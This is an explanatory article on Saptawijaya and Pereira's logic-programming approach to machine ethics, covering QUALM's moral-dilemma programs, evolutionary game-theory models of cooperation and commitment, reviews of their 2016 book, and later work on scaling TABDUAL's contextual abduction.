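Saptawijaya and Pereira used QUALM to model moral updating in a story about a robot that must rescue a princess from a castle. Gonçalo Lopes and Pereira had first programmed the story in ACORDA. Two guards stand in the way, a giant spider and a human ninja. The robot's survival value is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, and it counts as surviving a fight only if the value is above 0.6.

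The program contains two moral rules, both switched off at first, so the robot does not intend to save anyone. With the "utilitarian" rule on, the robot fights a guard only if it will survive, so it chooses the ninja. The princess then objects to killing a human. Her objection enters as an input context, "do not fight the ninja", which contradicts the solution in the table, so the robot can no longer save her. She next imposes a "knight" rule, which requires the robot to save her whatever the risk, and it dies fighting the spider.

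The story uses both halves of the system. EVOLP/R switches on the moral rules, and contextual abduction blocks the stored plan to fight the ninja.

### Tabling and moral intuition

Saptawijaya and Pereira also connected their techniques with the dual-process model of moral judgment. In this psychological theory, some judgments come from fast, automatic and largely emotional processes, others come from slow, deliberate reasoning, and the two sometimes compete. Saptawijaya and Pereira report in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* that brain-imaging experiments suggest the fast processes drive judgments that harming someone is wrong whatever the consequences, while deliberate reasoning drives judgments about saving the most lives.

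They model this competition with the older ACORDA technique. Integrity constraints represent the fast reaction against using harm, and a posteriori preferences represent the slower comparison of outcomes. The match is loose because, although ACORDA applies the constraints before the preferences, it must still work out what an action leads to before a constraint against intentional killing can reject it.

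They use tabling to model a different view, in which intuition and reasoning about rules work together. Once an agent has worked out a permissible action, it can retrieve that action from the table in a similar situation without deliberating again. The quick response still agrees with the principle behind the original decision. In the foggy Loop, for instance, QUALM reuses the stored option of diverting the trolley when it reconsiders the goal after the fog lifts.

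Reusing an answer stored in a table resembles a habit formed by earlier reasoning. It does not explain an intuition that arrives before any reasoning, because a table holds only answers the computer has already derived. The system also did not include emotion. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira considered emotion not directly suited to logic programming, at least for the time being.

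Saptawijaya and Pereira reported no experiment with people that tested the link between tabling and intuition. In *Abduction and Beyond*, they did suggest a study with human subjects, perhaps working with cognitive scientists, but it would examine which counterfactuals people use when they judge and justify actions.

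## The 2016 book and research at Universitas Indonesia since

Springer published Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Programming Machine Ethics* in February 2016. Saptawijaya was then an assistant professor at Universitas Indonesia, having finished his doctorate the year before. Selmer Bringsjord wrote the foreword; he had worked on ethical codes for robots using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. According to Springer's description, the book is aimed mainly at researchers, but also at legislators and military organisations.

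The book has two main parts and a coda. The part on the "individual realm" covers how a single agent reasons through a dilemma, the subject of the trolley programs and QUALM. The part on the "collective realm" covers how moral norms emerge in a population of agents, most of which hardly reason.

Pereira and Saptawijaya had divided the subject this way in a 2015 chapter, *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, where they credit the population research to Pereira and other co-authors, including The Anh Han. Saptawijaya's own research is on the individual side.

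### How cooperation spreads in a population

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which agents play a game with fixed strategies and tend to copy the strategies that earn more. The standard game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. Two cooperators then earn 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator gets −1. A player earns 1 more by defecting whatever the partner does, so defection spreads until everyone earns nothing.

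Pereira and his colleagues gave some of the agents modest mental abilities and studied whether cooperation could survive. In one model, an agent can propose a deal before the game. Both players promise to cooperate, and one who breaks the promise must compensate the other. The proposer gives up some of its payoff to make the offer. If the partner refuses, they do not play and neither earns anything.

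Two types of player try to exploit the proposers. Fake committers accept the deal and then defect. Commitment free-riders keep any deal they are offered but never pay to propose one, and they defect when there is no deal.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a proposal costs 0.5 and the compensation is 2. A fake committer who meets a proposer gains 3 by breaking its promise but pays 2 in compensation, which leaves it with 1. It would have earned 2 by keeping the promise, so faking leaves it worse off. The proposer loses 1 in the game, receives 2 in compensation and spends 0.5 on the proposal, so it still gains 0.5.

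Free-riders are harder to get rid of. A free-rider earns 2 from a proposer, who earns only 1.5. But two free-riders earn nothing from each other, while two proposers who split the cost earn 1.75 each. If p is the share of proposers in the population, the two strategies do equally well when

1.75p + 1.5(1 − p) = 2p

This gives p = 6/7. Proposing yields a higher payoff than free-riding when the share of proposers is below 6/7 and a lower one when it is above, so the population settles there. Players defect only when two free-riders meet, which happens in about 2% of games. If a proposal costs 1 instead of 0.5, the share of proposers falls to two thirds and the share of games with defection rises to 11%. This fits the general result that Pereira and Saptawijaya report: commitments produce substantial cooperation when the benefit of cooperating justifies the cost of arranging them. Commitments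 also produced more cooperation than punishing defectors without a prior agreement.

In the models of intention recognition, an agent uses signals and its earlier games with a partner to estimate what the partner is about to do, without knowing the partner's reputation. An agent that proposes a deal only when it is unsure of this estimate saves money and helps cooperation emerge. The gain is largest when deals are expensive and cooperation is very beneficial.

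In repeated games, players sometimes defect by mistake. Under tit-for-tat, a player copies the partner's last move, so one mistake can set off a long run of retaliation. Players can avoid this by apologising and paying compensation after a mistake, and a population of only such players cooperates perfectly. Fake apologisers, who accept compensation but never pay it, destroy this cooperation. Pereira and his colleagues found that apology led to high levels of cooperation only when players had first made a commitment and the compensation was large enough for the apology to be sincere.

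They also studied groups that create a public good, such as a shared resource. A group can refuse to create the good unless everyone agrees to contribute, or it can create the good and spend resources to restrict what non-contributors get from it. Restriction worked better, especially in larger groups.

In all of these models, good behaviour spreads because it earns a higher payoff. Fake committers die out because of the compensation, and nothing in the model represents faking as wrong. QUALM's test for double effect doesn't consider the agent's payoff. The two halves of the book therefore use different ideas of what a moral norm is, which makes the halves harder to connect.

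### The proposed link

Pereira and Saptawijaya propose putting agents that can reason morally into a population, where they could use that reasoning to adjust their strategies. They hope this would increase cooperation and that the results would eventually help engineers design groups of robots. They ask whether findings about small groups of reasoning agents also hold for evolving populations, and vice versa. They cite early results showing that, for certain learning methods, the findings do carry over in a broad class of situations, but they leave open which mental abilities this holds for in general.

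For human morality they think the answer is clearly yes, because human morality needs thought and also evolved in groups. Their evidence, from evolutionary anthropology, is less unified than that answer suggests. Nicolas Baumard argues that people became fair because they increasingly depended on being chosen as partners, not because of punishment. Christopher Boehm argues that morality began when bands of hunters punished members who broke the rules, which favoured people who could restrain themselves. Someone building a simulation would have to decide which of these to include.

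Boehm also complains that theorists have concentrated on cheats and neglected bullies, who take what they want. The complaint applies to the models above, in which fake committers, commitment free-riders and fake apologisers are all cheats, and none can take anything by force.

The agents in these simulations could switch strategies but could not combine parts of old ones into a new one. This falls far short of working out what to do from moral rules. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, their later summary of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira still list linking the two realms as future work.

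### How others received the book

Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, reviewed the book in *AI & Society* in 2017. In the passage Springer quotes, he praises its use of a "huge range of relevant work" from philosophy, psychology and AI, and its "well-crafted computer implementations". Kowalski was a sympathetic reader, since he had argued in a 2011 book that logic programming suits machine ethics.

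The philosopher Sean Welsh (2016) was even more enthusiastic, writing in *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics* that the book "cuts deeper and broader than any other book yet on the market". He also pointed out that it is mostly about how to program moral rules into machines, and much less about which rules to choose.

Saptawijaya and Pereira describe their aim in the same way in the summary chapter. They leave the dilemmas unresolved because philosophers disagree about them, and they want to show that logic programming can express the different views. They judge their programs by whether the programs give the results argued for in the literature. By that measure, a program that correctly implements a bad moral theory is as successful as one that correctly implements a good theory.

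They also acknowledge that the work covers only a small part of morality and that the programs represent the exchange of arguments in Scanlon's contractualism only informally. A proper model would need a formal system for deciding which argument defeats which, and they describe that as a separate research topic.

To show that others also think the field important, they cite the US Navy's funding of research on moral robots, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 agenda for AI safety research by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark.

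### The view from a 2020 survey

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi surveyed the field in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), written for a panel on machine ethics at the 2020 International Conference on Logic Programming. They give the work one paragraph, in which they credit Pereira "with several co-authors", list the moral topics and programming techniques, and name the systems ACORDA, QUALM and Probabilistic EPA, the last of which ran the jury example. They do not assess these systems individually, but they conclude that no solution developed so far by anyone seems fully convincing as a source of trusted moral behaviour, and that each captures some aspects of ethical decisions and misses others.

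They are nevertheless optimistic about logic programming. Moral rules usually have exceptions, which default negation handles well. People can also read the rules, so a system can explain its decisions. They contrast this with machine learning models whose inner workings are hidden from users.

They prefer a hybrid of top-down approaches, where the designer programs in a moral theory, and bottom-up approaches, where the machine learns from cases. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs are top-down by their definition, since a programmer writes all the moral rules in advance.

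Dyoub and colleagues want to combine such rules with inductive logic programming, which learns new rules from examples and background knowledge. MedEthEx, an advice system for medical dilemmas, had already used this technique to learn when one action takes precedence over another. The designer does not have to foresee every rule but must supply cases labeled with the right answers. People who disagree about morality, a problem Saptawijaya and Pereira set aside, would then disagree about how to label the examples.

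### Making abduction scale

Back in Depok, Saptawijaya continued to work on TABDUAL, now with Indonesian colleagues. TABDUAL's tables could fill up with far too many abductive solutions. *Tabling Optimization for Contextual Abduction* (Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya, 2020) describes two earlier attempts to deal with this problem, then presents a new one.

In 2017, Syukri Perkasa, Saptawijaya and Pereira made the system keep only minimal solutions. If fire alone explains the smoke, the system does not also store "fire and tear gas". In 2019, Muhammad Okky Ibrohim and Saptawijaya tried interned terms, a feature of XSB Prolog that stores repeated terms more compactly. This version was better at returning all the solutions to a query but took longer to find the first one. XSB could not combine the two techniques, so users had to choose between compact storage of every solution and a table of minimal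 ones.

All three papers used the same test problem, which comes from research on preventing cancer with drugs. The program has to explain why certain genes are active and others inactive, and it may assume that a drug induces or inhibits particular genes. The full query has eight parts. The 2017 version could answer the full query if the user built it up one part at a time and kept the tables of stored solutions between queries. If the user cleared the tables before each query, the program could handle only five parts.

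Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya changed how TABDUAL rewrites a program. They began with a fault in its treatment of integrity constraints, which they demonstrate with abstract letters. It is easier to see with one of the constraints from the cancer problem, which says that a drug cannot both induce and inhibit the same gene:

```
false ← induced(G), inhibited(G).
```

For example, the computer may have assumed that the drug induces genes 1 and 2 when the context already includes the assumption that it inhibits gene 2. This breaks the constraint. But TABDUAL treated the constraint like any other negated goal and looked for a way to make its body fail. It could pick gene 1, assume that the drug does not inhibit it, and stop without checking gene 2, thereby accepting a forbidden solution.

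The fault could also make TABDUAL reject a valid solution. If a solution assumed that the drug induces gene 1 and does not induce gene 2, TABDUAL could fail to find a consistent way to satisfy the constraint.

The new version computes in advance which combinations of assumptions would break a constraint. After each part of a query, it discards any solution containing one of these combinations. It also no longer adds assumptions such as "not inhibited" just to satisfy a constraint. Adding them could double the number of solutions in the cancer problem.

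This correction matters for machine ethics because a constraint that misses a violation could allow a forbidden action. The foggy Loop and the princess story, as printed, contain no integrity constraints, so the fault does not affect their verdicts. It would matter in a larger moral program with a general rule such as "never deceive a patient", which must hold for every patient.

The other change was to store less. If the rules for a statement contain only abducibles and simple facts, the new version does not table the answer, because the computer can easily work it out again when needed. This means repeating some work. Over a series of related queries on an artificial problem, the new version eventually needed more inference steps than the old one, though it always used less memory.

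On the cancer problem, with the tables cleared before each query and a limit of seven hours, the changes had these effects:

| Version | Parts of the query completed |
|---|---|
| Minimal solutions only | 5 of 8 |
| Minimal solutions, fewer tables | 6 of 8 |
| Minimal solutions, fewer tables, new constraint check | 7 of 8 |

Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya then simplified the problem itself by removing a piece of information that was the same in every statement. This saved more memory, but the program still could not finish the eighth part in time. They attributed the failure to the number and size of the solutions. The rewriting was not the cause, since they proved that it makes the program at most eight times as large as the original, plus four for each abducible and three more.

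The researchers who devised the cancer problem had avoided this by limiting their program's search depth, and they found the answers good enough. Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya could not compare results directly because neither of the Prolog systems they used could limit the search this way.

### Explanation and other work since 2020

Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya begin their paper by saying that AI systems need to justify critical decisions in terms people can understand. Saptawijaya was then leading a research project on the same theme, "Causation and Explanation to Machine Learning Models via Abduction", which ran from April 2020 to September 2021 according to Universitas Indonesia. Abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, suits the task in principle. The observation is the model's output, and the computer looks for features of the input that would account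 for it.

He returned to explanation in *Explainable clustering*, a 2025 review with Dewoprabowo and L. Y. Stefanus. Clustering programs sort data into groups without labels, so a user may not know why two items ended up together. The review covers methods for explaining the groupings, as well as the remaining problems.

In another 2025 paper, closer to his earlier work on logic, Saptawijaya, R. Nugroho and A. Krisnadhi used a large language model to extract logic rules from technical standards, so that a computer could check automatically whether a design complies. A language model could take over some of the rule-writing that people did for the moral programs, but someone would still need to check that the rules match the text. That check is easier for a technical standard than for a moral principle, because the standard has an agreed wording.

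His other recent publications cover a wider range of topics. A 2022 paper uses surrogate models, which are quick approximations of slow calculations, in the early stages of ship design, where engineers have to balance several goals. In 2023 he published a study of religious bias in Indonesian language datasets and ways to reduce it. This is an ethical problem in AI but falls outside machine ethics, because it concerns prejudice in the data a system learns from and does not require the system to reason about right and wrong. A 2025 survey with H. Ham and A. Arymurthy covers face anti-spoofing, the detection of photographs or masks used to fool face recognition systems. It examines how to keep detectors reliable under conditions that differ from those in their training data.

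None of these papers continues the work on moral programs. *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (Pereira, 2021) describes another book on machine ethics, published in 2020, which deals with the non-technical questions.

In January 2026, the website of Saptawijaya's faculty at Universitas Indonesia listed him as Vice Dean for Education, Research and Student Affairs. It listed his research interests as artificial intelligence, knowledge representation and reasoning, and computational logic.
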